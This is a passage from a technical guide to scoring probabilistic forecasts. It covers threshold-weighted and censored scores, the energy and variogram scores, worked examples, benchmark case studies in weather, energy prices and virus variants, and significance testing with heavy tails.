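This is the penalty for giving some probability to high prices that did not occur, and it is the same for every outcome up to 40. If the price is 60, the score is 15.1. A forecaster who exaggerated by predicting 60 with certainty every day would score 0 when the price is 60, but 20 on every day with a price of 40 or less.

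A simpler way to compute this score, described as censoring in scoringrules, is to raise every scenario below the threshold to the threshold, do the same with the outcome, and then compute the ordinary CRPS. In the example, the scenarios become five values of 40, one of 44.5 and one of 54.5.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS with a threshold of 1.64 is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. This restores the original ranking. For US growth one quarter ahead, the model with changing volatility again has a better score than the constant one (0.052 against 0.062).

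However, a weighted score is not necessarily better at identifying the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues compared two forecasts on samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. One forecast was a normal distribution and the other was an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution, so the mixture was better. As the threshold rose, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS favoured the mixture less often and the normal distribution more often.

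This happens because very few outcomes exceed a high threshold. If none do, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above the threshold, and the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. For example, an event with a 1% probability per day has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 days. In that case, a forecaster who ruled it out would score better than one who gave the correct probability.

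### Weighted scores for joint forecasts

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, extend the method to vectors. This is useful because several moderate values can do more damage together than one extreme value. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before seeing the outcomes, choose the region of interest, such as all price vectors with a total above 200, and a fixed point $x_0$ outside it.
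2. Replace every simulated vector outside the region with $x_0$, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Treat the realised vector in the same way.
4. Compute the ordinary energy score.

In symbols, the threshold-weighted energy score is

$$\mathbb{E}\|v(X)-v(y)\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|v(X)-v(X')\|,$$

where $v(z)=z$ inside the region and $v(z)=x_0$ outside it.

For the buyer in the toy example, only scenarios 3 and 6 have a bill above 200. With $x_0=(50, 50, 50, 50)$, the other five all become this point. The realised prices of 40, 50, 45 and 70 add up to 205, so they stay unchanged, and the score is 18.8. If the bill had been 200 or less, the score would have been 1.7, whatever the individual prices.

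The expected score is lowest only if the forecast is correct inside the region, including the region's total probability. How the forecast distributes the remaining probability outside the region has no effect. Any fixed $x_0$ outside the region keeps the score proper, but the choice affects how well the score distinguishes between forecasts. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, a point near the edge of the region worked better than the origin.

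*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) describes another solution. When the outcome falls in the region, the evaluator scores the forecast's distribution conditional on the outcome being there. This score is proper but does not depend on the probability the forecast gave the region. Two forecasters who give a flood probabilities of 1% and 90% would get the same score if they agreed on how severe a flood would be. Adding a Brier or log score for whether the outcome falls in the region corrects this.

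Censoring also works with other scores. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2026) show that any strictly proper score stays strictly proper for the region of interest when applied to censored distributions. According to a summary by the Tinbergen Institute, tests based on censoring had excellent power compared with other ways of focusing a score, both in simulations and in applications to financial risk, inflation and climate data.

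### Three days of heavy rain

Allen and colleagues applied the weighted energy score to three-day rainfall forecasts for 245 weather stations in and around Switzerland. The original forecasts came from a weather model with 21 scenarios. They corrected the marginal distribution for each day and then combined the days in four ways, which gave four forecasts that differ only in the dependence between days. They evaluated these four and the original on the autumns of 2018 and 2019. The weighted scores in the table use two regions, one with at least 25 mm of rain on each of the three days and one with at least 75 mm in total.

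| Forecast | Energy score | Weighted, 25 mm on each day | Weighted, 75 mm in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weather model | 3.33 | 0.102 | 0.674 |
| Corrected, independent days | 3.27 | 0.114 | 0.601 |
| Corrected, weather model's dependence | 3.27 | 0.113 | 0.600 |
| Corrected, Gaussian copula | 3.27 | 0.113 | 0.602 |
| Corrected, perfect dependence | 3.35 | 0.107 | 0.602 |

The original model and the forecast with perfect dependence have the worst energy scores but the best weighted scores for three wet days in a row. This suggests the best forecast overall may not be the best for a particular kind of flood. The original model is clearly the worst for the three-day total, which depends less on how the rain is spread over the days.

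The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak. The standard errors of the scores for three wet days are 0.010 to 0.012, about as large as the gaps between the forecasts. The reversal also depends on how the evaluator treats vectors outside the region. Allen and colleagues tried a second method that raises each day's rainfall to at least 25 mm, so that 60, 10 and 10 mm becomes 60, 25 and 25 mm instead of the fixed point. The original model then had the worst score again, 0.733 against 0.681 for independent days. This second score still depends on heavy rain that lasted only one or two days, which is much more common than heavy rain on all three.

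### A kernel metric for joint tails

*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines censoring with a different measure of distance, based on the signature kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two objects are. The signature kernel compares whole paths of several variables over time, including the order in which values occur. It gives a distance between the forecast distribution and the real one, much like the energy distance.

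Their censoring is gradual. A function $U$ rates how important each path is, for instance by how far total electricity demand exceeds capacity, and the path gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U-\tau)}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the importance at which the weight is one half, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. A path with a weight of 0.3 counts 30% as itself and 70% as the average path in the training data, which is fixed.

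Redhead and colleagues first tested the metric on simulated data. Ignoring the dependence between variables raised the energy score by 2%, the variogram score by 7% and one version of the new metric by 26%. But the new metric's value for the correct forecast also varied by 23% between runs, compared with 1% for the energy score. The larger increase is therefore not evidence that the new metric detects the error more reliably.

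A more practical test compared how well different metrics select the most useful of several pretrained forecasting models. In a currency portfolio task, the version of the metric designed for investors picked the best model in 16 of 20 trials, while the CRPS, the energy score and the variogram score never did. In a computing capacity planning task, the version designed for that task picked the best model in all 20 trials, but so did the variogram score and the quantile score. The variogram score also ranked the whole set of models better than the task-specific version did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 against 0.42. The 20 trials combine five random seeds with four settings of the decision problem, so they are less informative than 20 separate data sets would be.

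The third test used electricity demand during extreme weather. Redhead and colleagues compared each metric's ranking of the models with a ranking based on how well the models predicted the events themselves. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Event | Energy score | Signature metric, uncensored | Signature metric, censored for total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm | 0.265 | 0.736 | 0.864 |
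| Severe tropical storm | 0.004 | 0.480 | 0.592 |
| Typhoon | 0.343 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| Rain shower | 0.082 | 0.554 | 0.518 |

Most of the improvement over the energy score comes from the signature kernel. Censoring adds a little, and only for some events. For rain showers, the quantile score did better than all of these metrics, with a correlation of 0.615. Each storm type had only three to five events.

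Redhead and colleagues used the metric to compare six pretrained models. Sundial, which generates whole paths, won most often on unusual paths, in 18 of 48 comparisons. No model clearly won on total demand, and many comparisons were tied, probably because some of the test data contained no extreme cases. The researchers advise against using a censored metric alone, since two forecasts can be equally good in the tails but very different on ordinary days.

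### When the forecast sets its own threshold

Weighted scores are proper only if the region is the same for every forecast. *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called Tail-CRPS that breaks this rule. It adds up the Brier scores below the forecast's own 10% quantile and above its own 90% quantile, so a forecaster can move the thresholds by changing the forecast.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The correct forecast has thresholds of 10 and 90. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly from −12.5 to 112.5 has thresholds of 0 and 100, so no outcome lies beyond them.

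| Forecast | Expected score, own thresholds | Expected score, fixed thresholds of 10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 (correct) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| −12.5 to 112.5 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

The forecast that is too wide scores about eleven times better than the correct one with its own thresholds, but it scores worse when the thresholds are fixed.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the score is not strictly proper and that a model can lower it by widening its forecasts. They still consider it useful for comparisons because it is applied to all the models. But the score favours wide forecasts, so applying it to every model does not make the comparison fair. Their model, DeepLévy, which is designed to produce heavy tails, has a better Tail-CRPS than the closest competitor (0.461 against 0.479) but a worse ordinary CRPS (0.293 against 0.266).

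A separate check gives some support for DeepLévy's tails. Outcomes should fall below the forecast's 99.5% quantile in 99.5% of cases, and they did in 97.6% for DeepLévy and 96.5% for the competitor. However, for the two real data sets, Bitcoin returns and COVID-19 cases, the researchers tested the models only on periods they had selected for heavy tails. Selecting periods by what happened in them brings back the forecaster's dilemma, since even a calibrated forecast would probably look too narrow in such periods.

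## The same forecasts under each measure

Suppose the losses on two assets each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. Forecast A is this true distribution. Forecast B has the same marginals but no correlation. Forecast C is the single point (0, 0). The table shows the long-run result of each forecast. The last two rows are for the sum of the two losses, with a tail share of 2.5%.

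| Measure | A: truth | B: no correlation | C: point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CRPS, average of the two losses | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.798 |
| Energy score | 0.843 | 0.868 | 1.192 |
| Variogram score, $p=2$ | 0.32 | 2.88 | 0.48 |
| Log score | 2.33 | 2.84 | infinite |
| Expected shortfall of the sum | 4.44 | 3.31 | 0 |
| FZ0 loss for the sum | 1.49 | 1.77 | undefined |

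MAE and RMSE are the same for all three forecasts because each forecast has a mean and median of 0 for each loss. The CRPS penalises C for its missing spread but gives A and B the same score because their marginals are the same.

### Energy and log scores

To compute the energy score, it helps to look at the losses along two perpendicular directions, one in which they rise together and one in which they move apart. The true distribution has a variance of 1.8 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. A normal vector with mean zero and variances $a$ and $b$ in these directions has an average length of

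$$m(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\sqrt{a\cos^2\theta+b\sin^2\theta}\;d\theta.$$

The average distance from the outcome to the point (0, 0) is therefore $m(1.8,\,0.2)=1.192$, which is C's energy score. For A, the difference between a scenario and the outcome has twice these variances, so the average distance between them is $\sqrt2\cdot 1.192=1.686$. For B, the difference has variances 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the average distance is $m(2.8,\,1.2)=1.754$.

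| Forecast | Error term | Spread term | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.686 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| B | 1.754 | 0.886 | 0.868 |
| C | 1.192 | 0 | 1.192 |

C has the worst energy score despite having the smallest error term. Its score is 41% higher than A's, while B's is 2.9% higher than A's, so in this example the energy score penalizes missing spread far more than missing correlation.

The log score gives the same order but very different gaps between the forecasts. For A it is $\ln(2\pi)+1+\tfrac12\ln(0.36)=2.33$, and for B it is $\ln(2\pi)+1=2.84$. For C it is infinite because C assigns no probability to any outcome except (0, 0).

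### Why the variogram score puts the point ahead

The variogram score uses only the gap between the two losses. This gap has a true variance of 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4, so the squared gap averages 0.4. The variance of the squared gap is 2 · 0.4² = 0.32, which is A's score if the pair counts once. Any other forecast scores 0.32 plus the squared difference between its average squared gap and 0.4. B's average squared gap is 2, which adds 2.56, while C's is 0, which adds only 0.16.

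C therefore beats B because the two losses really do stay close together. The result also depends on the order $p$:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$ | 0.077 | 0.182 | 0.505 |
| $p=1$ | 0.145 | 0.534 | 0.400 |
| $p=2$ | 0.32 | 2.88 | 0.48 |

With $p=0.5$ the score compares square roots of gaps, which enlarges small gaps relative to large ones. The average root is 0.65 under the truth, 0.98 under B and 0 under C, so B is now closer to the truth than C. An evaluator who published results for only one value of $p$ could report either forecast as better, depending on the value chosen.

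### The risk of the sum

The sum of the losses has a variance of 3.6 under A and 2 under B. At a tail share of 2.5%, the expected shortfall of a normal loss with mean zero is 2.338 standard deviations, or 4.44 for A and 3.31 for B, so B understates the risk by 25%. C's expected shortfall is 0, the lowest and most misleading value in the table.

B's value-at-risk is 2.77, and the true sum exceeds it on 7.2% of days instead of 2.5%. The excess over this level averages 0.0608 over all days, so the FZ0 loss is

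$$\frac{0.0608}{0.025\cdot 3.31}+\frac{2.77}{3.31}+\ln 3.31-1=1.77.$$

For A, it is the logarithm of 4.44, or 1.49. For C, the formula would divide by zero.

B overstates the risk for an investor who holds one asset and has sold the other short. The expected shortfall of the difference is 1.48 under the true distribution, but B again gives 3.31, more than twice as much. The FZ0 loss for this position is 0.39 for A and 1.03 for B. Ignoring a positive correlation would therefore lead this investor to set aside too much capital, which is expensive but less dangerous than underestimating risk, as the first investor would.

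### Models that issue only points

Many models supply only a point forecast, like forecast C, but evaluators still want to rank them alongside probabilistic models. Evaluators usually treat the point as a distribution with all its probability at that one value, which makes its average CRPS equal to its MAE.

This penalizes a point-only model for omitting uncertainty. If errors are normal and both models are unbiased, the point-only model needs an MAE 29% below that of a calibrated probabilistic model to match its CRPS. Even a rough estimate of uncertainty is usually better than none. For a standard normal outcome, any normal forecast with mean 0 has a better expected CRPS than the point forecast 0 if its standard deviation is less than 2.83 times the true one. The point forecast still scores better than the calibrated forecast on about one day in five, when the outcome is within 0.26 of the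 point.

*LiveHouse-TS* applies this rule in its comparison of twelve models on ten live data sets. The table shows the average rank of five of the models, where 1 is best.

| Model | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 have the best RMSE but do poorly on the CRPS, although they lead the CRPS rankings of three older benchmarks with fixed test data. *LiveHouse-TS* largely attributes the reversal to how well models cope with changing conditions, but those conditions should also have hurt their RMSE on the same data. Computing their CRPS from point forecasts alone would produce this pattern. A general weakness on the CRPS is also less likely because the three models took turns in the lead with TabPFN-TS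 in separate weekly CRPS rankings for weeks 27 to 30 of 2026. Before using such a ranking, it is worth checking which models supplied quantiles.

The treatment is fair if users would receive only the point forecast. If the developer could easily have supplied a distribution, the resulting score mostly reflects the format of the submission. In that case, an evaluator can compare all the models on MAE or RMSE and rank only the probabilistic ones on the CRPS or energy score.

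Another option is to build a distribution from the point forecast's past errors. In the example above, adding randomly drawn past errors to C, separately for each loss, would produce forecast B. Drawing both errors from the same past day would preserve their correlation and produce forecast A.

Lettner and colleagues do something similar with NHITS, a neural network that forecasts 24 hourly electricity prices and minimises absolute error. They run it several times with random variations and use the results, together with calendar data, to estimate quantiles for each hour. The tuned versions have a CRPS of 16.6 to 17.1, compared with 19.9 for a simple benchmark that uses the prices at the same hour on the past 28 days as its scenarios. The quality of the point forecast matters more than how errors are added to it. Adding random past errors to last week's price gives a worse CRPS of 30.2.

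### Six forecasts with the same mean

*A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) presents artificial weather forecasts for studying how scores behave. Each forecast covers 101 locations along a line. In their comparisons, the outcome is close to 50 everywhere except around location 25, where a bump rises to 70. The six forecasts below all have a mean of 50 at every location, so none predicts the bump. To compute the energy score, Skok and Pic simulated 1,000 scenarios with very strong dependence between locations.

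| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation falls from 20 to 5 | 65.07 | 4.39 | 59.62 |
| Standard deviation of 10 | 65.07 | 4.48 | 59.78 |
| Standard deviation rises from 5 to 20 | 65.07 | 5.28 | 64.56 |
| Standard deviation of 20 | 65.07 | 5.84 | 70.68 |
| Two peaks, at 25 and 75 | 65.07 | 9.94 | 108.42 |
| Point forecast of 50 | 65.07 | 4.63 | 81.07 |

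The squared errors are identical because the forecasts have the same means. The CRPS and energy score rank the five probabilistic forecasts in the same order. Both give the best score to the forecast with the most uncertainty on the left, where the bump is.

The point forecast ranks third on the CRPS but fifth on the energy score. The CRPS scores each location separately, and at most locations the outcome is almost exactly 50. The point forecast is nearly perfect there, while a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 10 scores about 2.3 even though its centre is right. The point forecast's lower scores at these locations almost make up for missing the bump.

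The energy score uses a single distance for the whole line. For the point forecast, this distance is 81.07, which is $\sqrt{101}$ times the RMSE of 8.07. In the forecast with a standard deviation of 10, the scenarios are nearly flat lines at different heights. Their average distance from the outcome is about 116, but the spread term subtracts about 57. Because the bump already makes the distance large, adding spread increases the error term by less than it increases the spread term.

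Skok and Pic also tested forecasts that predict a bump in the wrong place. All have a standard deviation of 10.

| Mean forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in the right place | 0.19 | 2.34 | 25.19 |
| No bump | 65.07 | 4.48 | 59.78 |
| Bump 25 locations too far right | 109.52 | 5.96 | 82.44 |
| Dip instead of a bump, 50 locations too far right | 135.21 | 6.79 | 80.37 |

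Under all three measures, predicting no bump scores better than predicting one 25 locations away. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the misplaced forecast is wrong both where the bump occurred and where it was predicted. Under every measure, the two forecasts score the same when the shift is about 15 locations, so switching from RMSE to the energy score does not remove the problem.

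Unlike the other two measures, the energy score ranks the dip forecast slightly better than the misplaced bump. The dip forecast is too low in both places where it is wrong, so a scenario that runs somewhat higher along the whole line comes closer to the outcome in both. The misplaced bump is too low in one place and too high in the other, so shifting a whole scenario up or down can't correct both errors. With weaker dependence between locations, the scenarios would be less flat, and the ranking could change.

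### Energy prices and a few extreme scenarios

Real forecasts can show much larger disagreements. *Modeling Volatility and Dependence of European Carbon and Energy Prices* (Berrisch, Pappert and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the prices of carbon allowances, natural gas, coal and oil for the next 30 days. It fits each model to 1,000 days of data, draws 2,048 scenarios, and repeats this for 250 randomly chosen dates. The benchmark is a random walk, in which the expected future price is the current price, with constant volatility and dependence.

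The table compares three models with this benchmark. The energy score covers all four prices and all 30 days. The last model, which adds the effect of the previous day's price changes to a random walk, has the best energy score of all the models reported.

| Model | Energy score | Carbon RMSE, 1 day ahead | Carbon RMSE, 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, changing volatility and dependence | 9.4% better | 0.1% worse | 0.7% better |
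| Random walk on log prices | 12.1% better | 705% worse | 125% worse |
| Log prices, recent changes, changing dependence | 12.2% better | 272% worse | 114% worse |

The disagreement between the energy score and RMSE in the first row is harmless. A random walk has the same mean forecast whatever its volatility, so modelling the uncertainty better improves the energy score but leaves RMSE almost unchanged. Berrisch and colleagues attribute the small differences in RMSE to simulation noise.

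The other two models forecast the logarithm of the price, and converting a very high logarithm back can produce an absurdly high price. Some scenarios became infinite, so the researchers capped them at 100,000 euros. This affected fewer than 0.001% of the forecast values, but they suggest it may explain the poor RMSE.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. One scenario at the cap raises the mean of 2,048 scenarios by 48.8 euros. If this happened on one of the 250 dates, it would give an otherwise perfect forecast an RMSE of about 48.8/√250 = 3.1. The benchmark's RMSE for carbon one day ahead is 0.9. Combining the two gives √(0.9² + 3.1²) = 3.2, close to the 3.3 implied by the table for the model with the best energy score.

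The same scenario would hardly change the energy score. For a single price, it would raise the error term by 48.83 and the spread term by 48.80, so the score on that date would rise by about 0.02, a small penalty for putting a probability of 1 in 2,048 in the wrong place.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the forecast. The median would hardly move, and the mean would be off by 49 euros on that date. Expected shortfall at a tail share of 2.5% averages the worst 51 scenarios, so one scenario at the cap would raise it by nearly 2,000 euros.

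Toto-1.0 may have a similar problem in *LiveHouse-TS*. It has the worst average rank on RMSE, which uses its mean forecast, but a middling rank of 5.05 on percentage error, which uses its median.

The joint energy score also reflects little of a model's accuracy on carbon. The benchmark scores 162.0 on all four prices together, 146.7 on gas alone and 10.1 on carbon alone, so gas largely determines the ranking. For carbon alone, the best reported model was exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past prices, applied to log prices. It improved on the benchmark by 7.8%, compared with 6.1% for the overall winner.

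### Electricity prices: CRPS and energy score agree

The CRPS and energy score lead to almost the same conclusions in the study by Lettner and colleagues, who forecast the 24 hourly day-ahead prices for Germany and Luxembourg throughout 2024. They compared Moirai and ChronosX, two foundation models they fine-tuned on these prices, with two other kinds of model: NHITS with estimated quantiles, and a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that turns random noise into price scenarios. The table shows eight of the twelve model versions in their main comparison. Calibration error is the average gap between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes below it.

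| Model and size | CRPS | Energy score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronosX, large | 13.63 | 14.48 | 0.057 |
| ChronosX, small | 13.86 | 14.93 | 0.076 |
| Moirai, base | 14.22 | 15.55 | 0.042 |
| ChronosX, base | 15.60 | 16.60 | 0.066 |
| NHITS, tiny | 16.96 | 16.82 | 0.112 |
| Normalizing flow, base | 24.65 | 24.23 | 0.132 |
| NHITS, small | 27.99 | 29.26 | 0.143 |
| NHITS, base | 41.90 | 31.74 | 0.134 |

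All twelve versions have the same rank on the CRPS and the energy score. The energy score also depends on the marginals, and the models probably differ much more in how well they forecast individual hours than in how well they describe dependence. However, the largest NHITS version is 50% worse than the next one on the CRPS but only 8% worse on the energy score.

In Lettner and colleagues' other results, the only reversal is between the largest and smallest tuned versions of the normalizing flow. The largest has a better CRPS (25.00 against 25.41) but a worse energy score (25.31 against 25.13). The reversal is probably noise, since they trained each version only once and decline to name a winner when the CRPS differs by less than about 0.5.

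The normalizing flow was trained to minimise the energy score, yet its energy score is worse than that of every version of Moirai and ChronosX, which were trained with other loss functions. The choice of loss function evidently mattered less than the model and its pretraining data.

The order changes under calibration error. Moirai's base version has the lowest calibration error, but two versions of ChronosX beat it on both the CRPS and the energy score, which, unlike calibration error, penalise unnecessarily wide forecasts.

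### Weather: CRPS and RMSE agree

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) presents three versions of an AI weather model called ATLAS and compares them with GenCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind, on 28 start dates in 2020. Each model produced 56 scenarios for the 15 days after each date. The measures are the CRPS at each grid point and the RMSE of the ensemble mean, the average of the scenarios.

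The best version of ATLAS beat GenCast on both measures for about the first seven days. After that, the differences were no longer statistically significant. This version also beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts on both measures for most variables.

Some of this agreement follows from the mathematics. If forecasts are normal and have the right spread, the average CRPS is 0.564 times the RMSE at any given level of uncertainty. Reducing the error of the mean then improves both by the same percentage. Small errors in spread barely change this relationship. A standard deviation that is 10% too small raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3%, one that is 20% too small raises it by 1.1%, and one that is 50% too small raises it by 8%.

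The best version of ATLAS was slightly more overconfident than GenCast, as measured by the ratio of spread to RMSE, but its more accurate mean outweighed this in the CRPS. An evaluator who saw only the CRPS would not know that ATLAS was more overconfident.

Another version of ATLAS, trained to minimise the CRPS plus a term for spatial patterns, remained more overconfident than the others. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that training rewarded reducing errors more strongly than spreading the scenarios out. The small penalties above are consistent with this, because correcting a spread that is already nearly right improves the score very little.

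Neither measure shows whether a scenario looks like real weather, so the researchers also examined forecasts of Storm Dennis, which hit the British Isles in February 2020. They compared how the wind's energy was divided between large and small patterns. Two scenarios from the best version matched the real storm closely except at the smallest scales. This is useful evidence about spatial structure, but it comes from a single storm.

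### Virus variants: counts and proportions

*Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for the distribution and another for its mean. The models estimated the shares of up to ten groups of coronavirus variants in the 50 US states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. Every week for two years, each model estimated them for the previous 31 days, the current day and the next 10 days. Recent days need estimates too because laboratories take weeks to report their results.

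The energy score evaluates the forecast distribution of the number of samples of each variant. The Brier score evaluates the mean forecast of each variant's share. The table shows five of the thirteen models. "Flexible counts" means the model allows these counts to vary more than they would under simple random sampling.

| Model | Mean energy score | Median energy score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
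| Cubic trend, correlated variants, flexible counts | 1.998 | 1.205 | 0.264 |
| Linear trend, shared variance, flexible counts | 2.194 | 1.210 | 0.261 |
| Linear trend, correlated variants, simple counts | 2.277 | 1.199 | 0.262 |
| Cubic trend, shared variance, simple counts | 3.046 | 1.314 | 0.275 |
| Baseline with the same shares in every state | 2.739 | 1.257 | 0.268 |

The most complex model has the best mean energy score, but a simpler model with a linear trend has the best mean Brier score. The same model ranks last on both scores.

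One reason for the disagreement is that the Brier score ignores the forecast's spread. For a variant with forecast share $\pi$ and observed share $q$, its contribution before halving is

$$q(\pi-1)^2+(1-q)\pi^2=(\pi-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term is the same for every model, so the Brier score ranks models by the squared error of their mean forecasts, as RMSE does. The constant term also makes percentage differences between models smaller than they would be for the squared error alone.

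Forecasts for Georgia on January 11, 2023 show how spread affects the energy score. The most complex model and one of the simplest predicted similar average shares, with one variant group falling sharply and another rising. The complex model's intervals were wider and covered more of the observed shares, and it had the better energy score.

The two scores also weight places and dates differently, so spread is probably not the whole explanation. If a forecast puts one variant's share 10 percentage points too high and another's 10 points too low, the squared error of the shares is the same for any number of samples. The energy score uses counts, so its errors grow with the number of samples. With 500 samples, the forecast's mean counts are off by 50 for each variant, which puts them a distance of about 71 from the observed counts. With 5 samples, they are off by 0.5 each, a distance of about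 0.7. The mean energy score therefore gives much more weight to states and periods with many samples. The United States reported about 2,900 samples a day in 2022 and about 265 a day in 2024.

Models with a cubic trend did best relative to linear ones where there was more data, which would help them on the mean energy score. The most complex model leads on that score, but a model with a linear trend overtakes it on the median energy score, which depends much less on a few large values. The median still takes spread into account, so the change in ranking suggests that the weighting of large values matters, not just spread. Computing the energy score on shares instead of counts would show more clearly how much each explanation contributes.

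## How much data a comparison needs

Suppose again that two losses have a correlation of 0.8, that forecast A is the true distribution, and that forecast B treats the losses as independent. A beats B by an average of 0.51 on the log score and 0.28 on the FZ0 loss for the sum. The daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.80 for the log score and 2.46 for the FZ0 loss. An evaluator would therefore need about 20 independent days to have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage with the log score, and about 610 days with the FZ0 loss.

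These figures come from the approximation

$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the expected difference in score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation from day to day. Halving the difference quadruples the number of days. The factor 7.85 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether a difference in average scores could be due to chance. If $d_i$ is the score of forecast A minus the score of forecast B in case $i$, the test statistic is

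$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/n}},\qquad V=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{q}\gamma_j.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ cases apart. If the two forecasts have the same expected score, $t$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution when $n$ is large. A value below −1.96 is significant evidence for A, and one above 1.96 for B.

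For example, if the differences over 100 days have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.2 and $t$ is 2.5. But if differences on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.4, $V$ rises from 4 to 7.2 and $t$ falls to 1.86, which is no longer significant.

Serial correlation is common when forecasts look several steps ahead, because one surprise affects several overlapping forecasts. Lerch and colleagues note that the errors of ideal forecasts made $k$ steps ahead are correlated only if they are less than $k$ steps apart, so $k-1$ covariances are enough. Grothe and colleagues forecast one day ahead and use the ordinary standard deviation. But real models are not ideal, and a model that forecasts poorly during a turbulent month can produce correlated differences even one day ahead.

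In a joint forecast of 24 hourly prices, the 24 errors of a day are not independent cases. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends combining them into one loss per day to get a single test result for the whole forecast, and also testing each hour separately to see which hours a model forecasts better. The energy score already gives one number per day. For RMSE, the test uses the daily mean squared errors, because RMSE is not an average over days.

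Under the standard assumptions that Ziel and Berk list, the expected difference is constant over time and the covariances depend only on how far apart the cases are. They call these assumptions very restrictive but add that one can relax them substantially.

Testing many models also produces false positives. Lakatos compared eleven methods against the refined Schaake shuffle for wind speed. One method had a test statistic of 2.03 (p = 0.043) on the regularised Dawid–Sebastiani score. If all the methods were equally good and the eleven tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 43%, so this result alone is weak evidence.

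### Heavy tails and squared errors

The normal approximation works well for MAE and the energy score when there are many cases, because a single extreme outcome has a limited effect on the difference between two forecasts' scores. The absolute errors can never differ by more than the gap between the forecasts, and a similar limit applies to the energy score with exponent 1. If the forecasts are 40 and 45 and the outcome is 1,000, the absolute errors are 960 and 955, which differ by 5. But the squared errors differ by 9,575, compared with 75 if the outcome is 50.

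A tail index $\kappa$ often describes the size of extreme values. The probability of a value beyond $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\kappa}$, and the variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below 2. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) points out that squaring an error halves its tail index. An error with a tail index of 3 has a finite variance, but its square has a tail index of 1.5 and an infinite variance. The difference between two squared errors can also have an infinite variance, particularly if the forecasts are sometimes very far apart.

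More data does not solve this problem. In simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues, a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy up to 70% of the time, whatever the sample size. This happens partly because most samples contain too few of the rare, very large differences that would balance the many small ones. If the large differences are all positive and the cases are independent, their formula gives the test statistic a mean of about −0.8 at a tail index of 1.5 and −2.7 at 1.2, even though the forecasts are equally good.

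They propose taking the critical values from the data. For a sample of $n$ days, the evaluator computes the statistic for every run of $1.5\sqrt n$ consecutive days, or 47 days if $n$ is 1,000, and checks whether the full-sample statistic is extreme compared with these values. They applied the standard test and this version to forecasts of the risk in emerging-market exchange rates. The standard test found a volatility model significantly better than all nine competitors. With the new critical values, they could not reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past returns were as good as any of the more sophisticated ones.

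### Exceedances as the sample size

The FZ0 loss needs so many days because most of them add almost no information. The sum of the two losses stays below B's value-at-risk of 2.77 on 92.8% of days. On each of these days B scores 1.03 and A scores 1.33, so B leads by 0.29, which an evaluator can calculate from the forecasts alone. Only exceedances can reduce this lead. If the sum is 3.7, B scores 10.9 worse than A, which cancels its lead from 37 days without an exceedance.

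*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that, for scores of value-at-risk and expected shortfall in general, the difference between two forecasts' scores is known in advance unless the loss exceeds at least one of the two values-at-risk. The effective sample size is therefore the number of exceedances. For a correct value-at-risk with a tail share of 2.5%, 250 trading days contain about six exceedances.

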